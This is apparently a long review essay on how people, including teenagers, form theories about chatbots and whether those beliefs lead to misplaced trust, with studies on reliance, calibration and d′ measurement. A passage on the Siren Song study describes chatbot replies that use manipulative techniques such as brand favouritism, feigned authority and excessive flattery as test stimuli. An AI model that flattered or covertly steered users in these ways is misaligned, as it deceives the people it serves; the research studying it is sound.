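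A chatbot's even tone and links to rival news outlets make this easy to believe, and a chatbot has no career to protect or party to vote for. But the models behind the Indian interviewees' chatbots were trained largely on the media these people wanted to escape, and later training adds the preferences of developers and raters. Even a source without opinions can be wrong.

Only one of CNTI's interviewees wondered how much each source contributed to an answer. This person imagined an answer drawn 70% from Fox News and wanted an even split with CNN instead. An even split would be fairer to the two channels, but if one of them had the facts wrong, the change could put more or less of the error into the answer, and the reader couldn't tell which from the split alone.

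People who hold this theory are likely to rely on chatbots most for topics on which they distrust everyone else, often political disputes. A chatbot's answers on these topics can depend heavily on the model's training texts and the wording of the question.

Other users believe nearly the opposite, that the chatbot serves the company behind it. Participants in the Copilot study were wary of undisclosed advertising, which they knew from search engines and social media. Many also assumed that Microsoft had programmed Copilot to favour its own websites, but this bothered them much less, and one called it "just basic business".

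Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, tested which kinds of manipulation people notice. They showed eleven pairs of replies to 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. One reply in each pair used a manipulative technique, and the other answered the same request without it. In one pair, a user asks what colour of light is best before bed. Both replies recommend warm colours, but the manipulative one also suggests particular lamps, with prices.

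Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed favouritism towards brands and 29 noticed a chatbot pretending to have authority. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 noticed that a reply obscured the sources of its training data. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not clearly do better. These figures are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because participants saw the two replies together and an interviewer asked whether anything felt manipulative.

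This kind of suspicion improves a person's judgement only if she suspects the right things. Someone who looks for advertising and finds none may relax even when the chatbot is agreeing with a mistake in her question. Someone who does notice a sales pitch still learns little about whether the advice next to it is true. The recommendation of warm light, for example, was much the same in both replies.

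### A mind like a person's

A chatbot apologises, makes jokes and calls itself "I". According to In-Mind, people quickly form beliefs about such a system because they talk to it through the same channel they use to talk to each other. One participant in the Copilot study treated it as "a conversation, like if there was a person in front of me". In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, some pupils compared generative AI to a friend, a brain or a wise person.

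The largest study of such comparisons suggests that they became more common after ChatGPT appeared. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, including tools, brains, gods and thieves.

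They also measured *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human qualities to something nonhuman. For a metaphor such as "AI is a teacher", they used a language model to calculate how probable the sentence is with "he" or "she" in place of "AI", and how probable it is with "it". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so it is above zero when the human pronouns are more likely. Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34%, and warmth, which covers qualities such as friendliness and kindness, rose by 41%.

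These scores measure people's language, which is an uncertain guide to their beliefs. A person who compares AI to a teacher may mean only that it explains things. The question was also about AI in general, so some people may have been thinking of robots or image generators. CNTI had a similar difficulty with interviewees who talked about what chatbots "know" and "think". Some clearly used the words as shorthand, but for others the words seemed to add to their confusion.

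Human-likeness and trust don't always go together either. The metaphors and scores together accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI, but people who compared AI to a thief, which is a human figure, tended to trust it less. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men, although earlier research had found that women trust AI less. Since everyone gave the metaphor and the trust ratings in one sitting, it would take an experiment to show whether one caused the other.

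The theory is right that chatbots can do many things that once required a mind. Lin says current models have "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not the understanding that comes from having a body and experiences. Talking to a chatbot as if it were a person can also be a good way to get a useful answer.

The mistakes come from assuming that a chatbot works like a person in other ways. CNTI's interviewees often supposed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, as a careful colleague would, and that its answer therefore reflected them accurately. They were also more patient with chatbots than with news articles. Well over half had received wrong information from a chatbot at least once, but they gently corrected it and kept using it.

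Users who correct a chatbot may wrongly think they have taught it something, as they would have taught a person. Suppose the schoolgirl tells the chatbot that the railway came four years later, and it thanks her and gives the new date. Lin distinguishes three places where a chatbot's information can be: the weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use; the current conversation, which is available to the model only while it fits into the model's input; and, in some products, notes stored outside the model and added to later conversations. Her correction may therefore last until the end of the chat, or longer in her own account, but a classmate who asks the next day will get an answer from the same weights as before.

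### One intelligence that is good at everything

People expect abilities to go together. They assume, for example, that a classmate who solves the hardest problem in the maths book can also add up a bill. People may make the same inference about a chatbot because it answers questions about calculus, cookery and local history in the same window and the same fluent style. Smart speakers seem to have the opposite effect. Research that Seymour and colleagues review found that giving a voice assistant a physical body made people think of it as a specialist.

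The evidence on who holds this theory is thinner than for the others, since the Searchlight survey did not ask about it. Seymour and colleagues cite experiments in which people overestimated AI agents' abilities compared with their own and regarded the agents as a single, unified intelligence, even when they saw evidence against it. The researchers call this a "general intelligence bias". One of the emotional-support users described generative AI as "Google but times 100", which suggests a similar idea, though the user could also just have meant that it is very useful.

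The theory is partly true, since the same model can write code, translate and explain photosynthesis, and a new version often improves at many tasks at once. But the theory could lead the schoolgirl to trust a date the chatbot had guessed for the railway because it had solved every problem in her maths book.

People can generalize from a chatbot's failures in the same way. According to the same review, people whose first experiences reveal a system's weaknesses go on to underestimate it. People also tend to decide that a chatbot either can or can't do something. A boy who catches a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word may give up on it for chemistry too.

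### Theories that underrate chatbots

The "correct" answer in the Searchlight survey can itself become a misleading theory. A language model does predict one piece of text after another, but a system that has searched predicts its answer from a page it has just retrieved, and one that reasons first predicts it from its own attempts at the problem. "Guessing the next word" describes each step but leaves out the information that guides it.

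Lin compares language models that all predict the next word, some with tools and some without. GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

This theory is one of six misconceptions that Lin finds among researchers, journalists and institutions as well as ordinary users. Lin did not survey anyone and so cannot say how common each one is.

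| Misconception | What is right in it | Mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are just autocomplete | The first stage of training is next-word prediction | Dismissing what the whole system can do, especially with tools |
| They give the average of the internet | Training fits common patterns in text | Assuming that answers must be bland, when prompts and settings can change them |
| They just memorise their training text | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every answer as a copy |
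| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may store information separately | Expecting a model to learn from a chat, or designing products as if nothing carried over |
| Later training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Expecting to find an unbiased model underneath |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They can do many tasks without a human-like mind | Crediting them with beliefs, or dismissing their abilities |

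Several of these beliefs make chatbots seem worse than they are. A pupil who thinks a chatbot gives the average of the internet will expect its answers to be about as good as a typical web page. Yet PaperQA2, a system that finds and combines scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on questions about the research literature. PhD-level experts reached 73.8%, with full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

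Even careful researchers repeat such slogans. CNTI corrects its interviewees' talk of "thinking" by stating that chatbots' answers come from patterns and algorithms and are "not based on reasoning". At best, that only partly describes models that work through a problem before answering.

Underrating a chatbot can lead to worse decisions when it is good at the task. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors with GPT-4 may have gained so little because they trusted it too little, or because they wrote poor prompts. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and an AI system first assessed each case separately, and the AI then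 synthesized the two assessments. These doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for doctors with conventional resources.

### Several theories in one person

Few people apply a single theory consistently. Of the 24 people in the emotional-support study, 22 described what Volpato and colleagues call an "artificial human", a mental model that combines human-like and machine-like qualities. One participant, whom the researchers call April, said that AI "can't have thoughts or feelings or opinions of its own", but in the same interview she said that it "wants to tell you" what you want to hear, and compared its attempts at informality to a father trying out young people's slang. Another, Syrl, said that it had no real emotions but also that it was perhaps a best friend.

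A person can hold two reasonable beliefs about a chatbot and expect different things from it depending on which one she has in mind. April, for example, could believe that a chatbot has no opinions and also that its training makes it flatter people. The first belief might reassure her that it won't judge her, while the second would make her doubt its praise.

People also change theories between products. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 American adults go through most of a hotel booking with both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, then draw where their information went. All 21 left out OpenAI and drew ChatGPT as an agent that passed their request straight to a booking service. Only nine drew Gemini the same way, without Google. The other twelve included Google. Four of them drew Gemini as the main player, four as a window onto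 Google, and four as the same thing as Google.

More than half of the participants used a different mental model for the same task, apparently because they already knew Google and had ideas about what it does with data. They generally trusted ChatGPT's arrangement more, and Wang and colleagues link this to the participants' simpler picture of it. The study was about privacy, so it does not show that beliefs about accuracy change in the same way.

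Switching by task probably works similarly. A person needs only enough of a theory to predict what will happen next, and the task or the screen suggests one. When the schoolgirl looks up a date and sees a list of links, she may think of a library. When she asks whether her essay is fair to both sides, she may think of an impartial judge. When she describes a quarrel with her sister and gets a kind reply, she may think of a friend. She seldom does all three at once, so she has little chance to notice that the theories conflict.

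An interviewer therefore has to ask about particular tasks, using questions that people with different theories would answer differently. One such question is "You ask a chatbot twice when the railway came here, and it gives you two different dates. What happened?" A teenager who thinks the chatbot works like a database may say that it found a different page or that someone updated the record. One who thinks it follows written rules may call it a bug, and one who thinks it is like a person may say that it wasn't sure or had misremembered. A teenager who says that it makes up the answer from scratch each time is closest to the truth for a chatbot that hasn't searched. To test whether the teenager believes the chatbot has general intelligence, the interviewer can add that it has just solved a very hard maths problem, and ask whether that makes the teenager any surer about the railway.

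The interviewer then repeats the first question with a different task: "You ask it twice whether your essay is any good, and it gives you two different verdicts." If the girl said earlier that the chatbot had found another page about the railway but now says that it has changed its mind about her essay, she has at least two theories of how it works. A survey that allowed only one answer would record only her theory for whichever task she had in mind.

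## Measuring misplaced trust and tracing it to a belief

To tell whether someone's trust in a chatbot is misplaced, a researcher has to compare it with how often the chatbot is right. Testing whether a false theory is to blame requires changing only the theory and seeing whether the trust changes too.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Many researchers measure trust by asking people to rate a statement such as "The agent is trustworthy" from 1 to 7. The rating doesn't measure how often the chatbot is right. If a student chooses 6, that is probably too high for a chatbot that gets half of her questions wrong, but it may be too low for one that gets one in a thousand wrong.

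*Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a more careful questionnaire, the Trust-In-LLMs Index, which has the same problem. The part called "reliance" uses people's reports about themselves and doesn't check whether the answers they relied on were right.

Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point to recent evidence that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI when they should. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) mentions an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of a task changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it.

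### Counting both kinds of mistake

A better test uses answers that the researcher has already checked. The student reads each one and decides whether she would use it. She can accept a wrong answer, which Raees and Papangelis call over-reliance, or reject a right one, which they call under-reliance.

She can also rate how sure she is of each answer, from 0 to 100. The *calibration gap* is her mean confidence minus the percentage of answers that are right. If she is 92% sure on average and 80% of the answers are right, her gap is +12 points. A negative gap means she is not confident enough.

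Participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They tended to overestimate it. The paper uses "calibration gap" in a different sense, for the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to that answer. If a model is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, a person who is also 95% confident has no gap in this sense, but has a gap of 25 points when their confidence is compared with the model's accuracy.

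Someone can have a calibration gap of zero and still be unable to spot errors. A student who is 80% sure of every answer, including the invented book titles, has no gap if 80% of the answers are right, but she can't use her confidence to decide which ones to check. *Discrimination* is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and researchers often measure it with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime").

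Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, explain how to apply it to AI. The *hit rate* is the share of right answers that a person accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Each rate is then converted to a z-score, which is a position on a bell curve in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, 84% has a z-score of about 1, and 16% about −1. Then

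d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, whether she is trusting or suspicious. d′ uses z-scores because the difference between the raw percentages would change whenever she became more or less willing to accept answers in general, even if her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed the same. The difference between the z-scores would not change, provided that her impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

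In this invented example, a student judges 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. She does this three times with comparable sets of answers: at the start, after a general warning that chatbots make mistakes, and after a correction that helps her spot likely guesses.

| | Right answers accepted, out of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | d′ | Good decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75 | 15 | 0.86 | 80 |
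| After a general warning | 55 | 10 | 0.49 | 65 |
| After a useful correction | 74 | 6 | 1.96 | 88 |

At the start her hit rate is 75/80, or 93.75%, which has a z-score of 1.53. Her false-alarm rate is 15/20, or 75%, which has a z-score of 0.67. The difference is 0.86. She makes 80 good decisions, because she accepts 75 right answers and rejects 5 wrong ones. (She would have done equally well by accepting everything, since for every wrong answer she rejected, she also rejected a right one.)

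The warning lowers the user's trust but makes her decisions worse. She accepts 65 answers instead of 90, and half of the wrong ones instead of three-quarters. But she rejects 20 more right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones, and her d′ falls. The warning would seem to work if a researcher looked only at trust. After the useful correction, the user accepts 80 answers, more than after the warning, and makes 88 good decisions.

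Counting good decisions treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. The warning would be worth having if the first did more than four times as much harm as the second, which is plausible for medicine doses but probably not for homework. With the correction, she rejects one more right answer but accepts nine fewer wrong ones, so it is an improvement in almost any setting.

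Twenty wrong answers are too few to say much about one student, because each one she accepts raises her false-alarm rate by five percentage points. If she rejected all twenty, d′ would be infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly. The measures are more useful for comparing groups.

### What people do with AI advice

A student who accepts a chatbot's answer may have believed it already. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the AI's. Researchers therefore often ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice and then ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them used a sequence like this.

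If the answer is a number, people may also move only part of the way toward the chatbot's answer. Suppose a pupil guesses that the railway came in 1850, the chatbot's date is 1870, and she settles on 1865. She has moved three-quarters of the way, so the *weight of advice* is 0.75. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this as the only usual measure that also works for numerical answers.

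When people have already committed to an answer, they seem to undertrust AI more than they overtrust it. Berger and colleagues reanalysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. People were therefore poor at telling good advice from bad (d′ of about 0.43), and they also followed the AI's advice too rarely.

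These were mostly specialised systems that classified cases. People may also defend a judgement they have already made, whereas someone who asks a chatbot when the railway came usually has no date of her own to defend. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, therefore left out students' first answers. In autumn 2023 they added GPT-4 to a quiz application at an American university, where it replaced students' usual peer tutors for half an hour. They analysed 315 conversations with 182 students on subjects such as physics and economics.

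In 46 conversations, students ignored a correct and relevant answer from the chatbot and then got the quiz question wrong. They followed a wrong answer and got the question wrong in only 13 conversations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on the chatbot.

But the students had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The chatbot gave 212 correct and relevant answers, 56 wrong ones, and 47 that were correct but didn't address the student's question. Students followed 131 of the 212 (62%) and 30 of the 56 (54%), so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good answers from wrong ones (d′ was about 0.2). Describing them simply as too sceptical is misleading, because they were more likely to follow a wrong answer than to ignore a good one (38%).

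The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Another language model labeled whether each answer was correct and whether the student had followed it, and its labels matched those of human judges a little over 85% of the time. Of the 30 attempts in which students followed a wrong answer, 17 still ended in a correct quiz answer, so either some labels were mistaken or some of the chatbot's errors didn't matter. In 66 conversations, students followed a correct answer and still got the question wrong, for instance by putting the wrong number into a correct formula.

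None of these figures measures what the students thought the chatbot was doing. A student may have followed a wrong answer because she thought the chatbot was quoting a textbook, or because she was running out of time.

### Changing what people believe about a chatbot's motives

The best way to find out whether a belief affects trust is to give different beliefs to randomly chosen groups. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) did this with beliefs about a chatbot's motives in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, they recruited 310 people to try a mental health companion for about half an hour. They told one group that it cared about users' wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it would try to deceive them. About half of the people talked to a chatbot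 that used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s that follows written rules.

Most people who heard the caring description (88%) or the neutral one (79%) believed it, but only 44% of those told that the chatbot was manipulative did. Afterwards, everyone rated how trustworthy the chatbot was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings that Pataranutaporn and colleagues report.

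| What people had heard | GPT-3 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about users | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |

The description clearly affected trust in the GPT-3 chatbot but made no reliable difference to trust in ELIZA, which people found repetitive and often nonsensical however it was described. A description may therefore matter mostly when people can't easily judge the chatbot from the conversation itself.

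The researchers also grouped people by the motive they ended up perceiving. Among those who talked to ELIZA, people who thought it cared rated its trustworthiness at 3.13, compared with 1.88 for those who thought it had no motives. The groups in this comparison were not random, so the difference may not be an effect of belief. People who happened to have a better conversation may have concluded both that ELIZA cared and that they could trust it.

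Even in the randomly assigned groups, the belief may have worked partly by changing the chatbot's replies. Everyone used the same program, but people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly as time went on, and its replies became warmer in turn.

The experiment is good evidence that a belief can cause trust, but it can't show that the belief caused overtrust, because the researchers didn't score the chatbot's advice. People who had heard that the GPT-3 chatbot cared also rated it as more effective at giving mental health advice (4.52, compared with 3.65 in the no-motive group), but we can't tell which group's rating was more accurate.

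### Presenting chatbots as machines, tools or companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) did include right and wrong answers. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One explained how language models generate text, another described the tasks they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions.

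In the first study, in November 2024, 470 American adults watched one of the videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired. The group that saw the video about companions gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. But it did not trust the models' output more, rating its trust at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for the group that saw the video about tools.

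The second study, in August 2025, had 604 participants. Each answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, after reading a response to each question from a fictional system called Theta. The responses were either right or wrong and either consistent or self-contradictory, and every participant saw two responses for each of the four combinations. One self-contradictory response began by confirming that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

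The videos barely changed how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was 76.6% with the companion video, 75.1% with the machine video, 74.4% with the tool video and 75.8% with no video. People agreed with Theta about 71% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong, which makes d′ slightly negative. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people could tell right responses from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues chose questions that few people would know the answers to, and some participants may have already held a false belief that matched Theta's wrong answer.

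People were much better at noticing contradictions. They agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the inconsistent ones. The gap was wider among those who had watched the video about machines, who agreed with 87% of the consistent responses and 57% of the inconsistent ones. This suggests that understanding the mechanism made them more alert to contradictions.

But noticing contradictions could not have improved their answers in this experiment, because Theta's right responses contradicted themselves as often as its wrong ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction usually would signal an error, since two contradictory statements can't both be true. The video might therefore help more in everyday use than it did here, but nobody can tell from these data.

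The study's measure of reliance also has a weakness: with only two possible answers, a person who ignored Theta completely would still agree with it about half the time. The companion video's effect on beliefs was fragile too. People who had watched it and then worked with Theta rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who had watched it but not yet used Theta.

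### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

People can credit a chatbot with *intelligence*, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, or with *experience*, such as happiness, fear and guilt, and these beliefs may affect trust in opposite ways. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's mental states from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

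The same people answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier. It was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants were on their own.

When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, with 62.7% of their first answers right and 63.1% of their final ones. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who thought it had more capacity for experience, such as feelings, took it somewhat less often. Perhaps people expect a system with feelings to be erratic on factual questions.

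Questionnaires alone would have given the wrong impression of who took ChatGPT's advice. People who thought it might be conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take the advice and, if anything, slightly less likely (−0.10). Even ratings of trust on this particular task, which had a correlation of 0.58 with taking advice, accounted for only about a third of the variation in how much people took it.

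Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so these links may not be causal. Past help from ChatGPT, for example, could lead a person both to consider it intelligent and to take its advice. The task itself is less likely to have produced the beliefs, since people's ratings of intelligence and experience were similar whether they gave them before or after the task.

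The two opposite links might help explain why the companion video had so little effect on reliance. The video raised people's ratings of both cognitive and emotional capacities. If attributing intelligence to a chatbot makes people rely on it more and attributing feelings to it makes them rely on it less, the effects could have cancelled out. To test this, researchers would need one video that raises only attributed intelligence and another that raises only attributed feelings.

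### People who know more about chatbots

If false theories cause overtrust, people who know how chatbots work should judge them better. In *GenAI-101*, Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi (2025) tested 568 American undergraduates in spring 2024. Fourteen questions measured the students' knowledge of topics such as how language models generate text and why they get mathematics wrong. In another 17, students rated how likely a chatbot was to do a given task correctly. The researchers gave the same tasks to three chatbots, five times each, and counted a student as overestimating when the rating was more than one point too high on a five-point scale.

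Students overestimated the chatbots more often than they underestimated them. For example, 84% thought a chatbot was very likely to list five words that each contain exactly two of the letter "a", but the chatbots tended to give words such as "banana". Students who knew more overestimated the chatbots on fewer tasks, with the share falling by 6.35 percentage points for each additional unit of knowledge (about one standard deviation). But computer science students also underestimated chatbots more often than others did, on 15% of tasks compared with 12%, so some of their caution may have been general distrust.

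A lower rating of trust can be even harder to interpret. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students aged 18 to 35 at the University of Edinburgh. Students who thought they understood language models rated their trust in ChatGPT at 3.06 out of 5, while the rest rated it at 3.35. The difference only just reached statistical significance. Bouyzourn and Birch didn't test what the students understood or how reliable ChatGPT was for them, so the less trusting group's judgment may have been more accurate or less accurate.

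Neither study can show that knowledge changed anyone's trust. One of the Edinburgh students, whom the researchers call Ishaan, said he understood how the model worked. He also said he had looked up references from ChatGPT and found that they didn't exist. A bad experience like this could lower a person's trust whether or not they understood how the model worked, and could also lead them to read about it. Naturally cautious people may both learn more about chatbots and trust them less.

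The link in the American study also comes partly from how the study tested knowledge. The test included questions about hallucinations and other weaknesses, and a student who has learned about these weaknesses will expect chatbots to fail at the tasks they affect. Such knowledge may become a disadvantage as chatbots improve. Reasoning models can count letters, so a student who learned in 2024 that chatbots can't will underrate them.

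### Trusting machines and being polite to them

People can trust a chatbot without a theory of how it works. The *machine heuristic* is a rule of thumb that a machine's output is accurate and unbiased. It is close to the belief in a neutral machine, but people can apply it without thinking about the mechanism, as most people do when they accept a calculator's answer. The rule works well for calculators, but it can lead people to trust wrong answers from programs that guess.

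The experiments described above only weakly test whether people trust a chatbot because they think of it as a machine. Chen and colleagues' video about machines did not increase agreement with Theta, as it should have if calling something a machine were enough to make people trust it. But the video also explained how a language model produces text, which might have stopped viewers from thinking of the model as a calculator. Colombatto and colleagues came closer by presenting human advice as ChatGPT's, but they would have needed another group that knew the advice came from people to see whether the label "ChatGPT" made it more convincing.

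People also treat computers socially, for instance by thanking them, while knowing that they are computers. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found people consistently attribute beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none.

People who treat a chatbot socially don't always trust it. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 Swedish and Norwegian adults aged 20 to 30 who used Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, for four weeks. Several greeted it or were polite to it almost by instinct, but many participants were reluctant to rely on it for facts, often because it gave no sources. Some trusted it less because its friendliness seemed false. Among the Edinburgh students, too, seeing ChatGPT as more human-like did not reliably predict greater trust in it.

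### Other reasons for relying on wrong answers

A student may accept a wrong answer for reasons that have little to do with her theory of chatbots, such as how fluent the answer is. *The Embodied Hijack* describes research in which people took fluent output as evidence of understanding, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the explanations were no more accurate. Good writing could sway both a student who thinks of a chatbot as a library and one who thinks of it as autocomplete, so correcting either theory might do little to reduce misplaced trust.

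People can rely on a chatbot they hardly trust because it is convenient. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted AI less than human experts but used it more, because it was always available and nobody judged them for asking. One student knew that AI makes things up but still said, "I use it way more than I probably should." An easier way to ask a teacher without embarrassment would probably help this student more than a warning that chatbots make mistakes.

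Relying on a chatbot can be reasonable when the stakes are low. One My AI user followed its carbonara recipe, risking only a bad dinner. A researcher who recorded only whether people followed the advice would count him the same as someone who followed a chatbot's medical advice. Asking how confident he was would help to show whether he trusted the answer or didn't much care if it was wrong.

Good past experience can also raise trust, sometimes rightly. The Edinburgh students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less, although people who trust it more may use it more. But users take the mistakes they miss for correct answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a pupil notices one error in five. After 100 answers, about 98 will have seemed right to her, so from her point of view she will have good reason to trust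 it too much. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, participants had little way to learn which advice was wrong, and they followed the advice at least as often in the second half as in the first.

### Testing the theory that chatbots look things up

None of the experiments above changed the schoolgirl's theory about where answers come from. A researcher could test its effect on trust by giving two randomly assigned groups the same 100 answers from a chatbot that hasn't searched the web. One group would first read a short explanation that the chatbot has no books or web pages to consult and generates dates and titles from patterns. The other would read an equally long passage on the history of chatbots. Everyone would then decide which answers to accept and rate their confidence in each.

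The explanation is also a kind of warning, so the experiment needs a third group that reads only that the chatbot is often wrong. If this group changes as much as the first, correcting the theory added nothing. The researcher should also check that the theory changed, by asking participants before and after the explanation where a particular book title in the chatbot's answer came from.

If the look-up theory was causing overtrust, the explanation should mainly make people reject wrong answers about obscure matters, such as a date for a branch line given with a book title. They should still accept Einstein's birthday about as often as before, and d′ should rise. The effect should be largest among people who held the look-up theory at the start. If acceptance falls by the same amount for every kind of answer, the explanation has only made people warier. If people give up the theory but still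 accept the same wrong answers, something else is causing the overtrust.

The researcher could then use other groups to help identify what causes the misplaced trust. One group could get answers rewritten in clumsy prose to test fluency, another could have a reliable source one click away to test convenience, and a third could be paid for each good decision to raise the stakes. To test past experience, the researcher could start a group with a run of answers whose errors are easy to see. A girl who rejects the railway date only when the prose is clumsy was probably trusting the style, even if her own explanation is about libraries.

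## Assessing overtrust in adolescents

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were adults, but the girl with the railway essay is 14. Researchers know a lot about how much adolescents use chatbots, less about how much they trust them, and very little about how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

### How much adolescents use chatbots

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of the teenagers surveyed, 64% used chatbots, 57% had used one to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 12% to look for emotional support or advice. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% had never used one for schoolwork.

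NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on two American surveys from late 2026, which suggest that many children start using chatbots before their teens. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. By 13, the minimum age on most popular chatbots, nearly three-quarters had. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 had used one. Combining these figures with Pew's wouldn't show how fast use is growing, because the surveys covered different ages and asked different questions.

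Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so its sample includes young adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. But in the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month.

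How often adolescents use chatbots doesn't show how much they believe the answers. One 15-year-old told NPR that he has chatbots write practice questions, which he then answers. He may use a chatbot every day and believe few of its claims, while a student who asks it one question a month might copy the answer into her essay.

### What surveys about trust measure

BriefTea's *47% of England's youth trust AI more than humans for facts* summarises a report based on an August 2026 survey of over 4,000 people aged 11 to 24. The 47% figure is about epistemic trust, but it isn't evidence of overtrust, because a question about "humans" in general doesn't distinguish between friends and experts. A good chatbot can answer more factual questions correctly than most of the people a 14-year-old could ask, so she would often be right to prefer it to a friend, though probably wrong to prefer it to the town's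 archivist on the date of the railway.

The teenagers Pew surveyed were fairly sceptical when they compared AI with people on particular tasks. About a third thought AI would be better at teaching a skill, and about a quarter thought it would be worse. For each of the other tasks, including driving and medical diagnosis, at least as many expected AI to do worse as expected it to do better. Some of this scepticism may be undertrust. In the 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone scored well above doctors using conventional resources, although diagnosing a patient also involves examining them.

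Other survey questions are about technology companies. Common Sense Media's *Teens, Trust, and Technology in the Age of AI* describes a survey of over 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 18. About six in ten doubted that technology companies would put teenagers' mental health ahead of profits. A teenager can hold that opinion of a company and still believe everything its chatbot tells them about photosynthesis. Over a third of the teenagers said that fake content online had misled them. The true share must be higher, because those who never realized they had been misled couldn't report it.

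Reported confidence is ambiguous too. About a quarter of the teenagers Pew surveyed were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, but some may have meant that they can spot mistakes, and others that they can get an essay out of ChatGPT quickly.

### How feeling free to speak became trust

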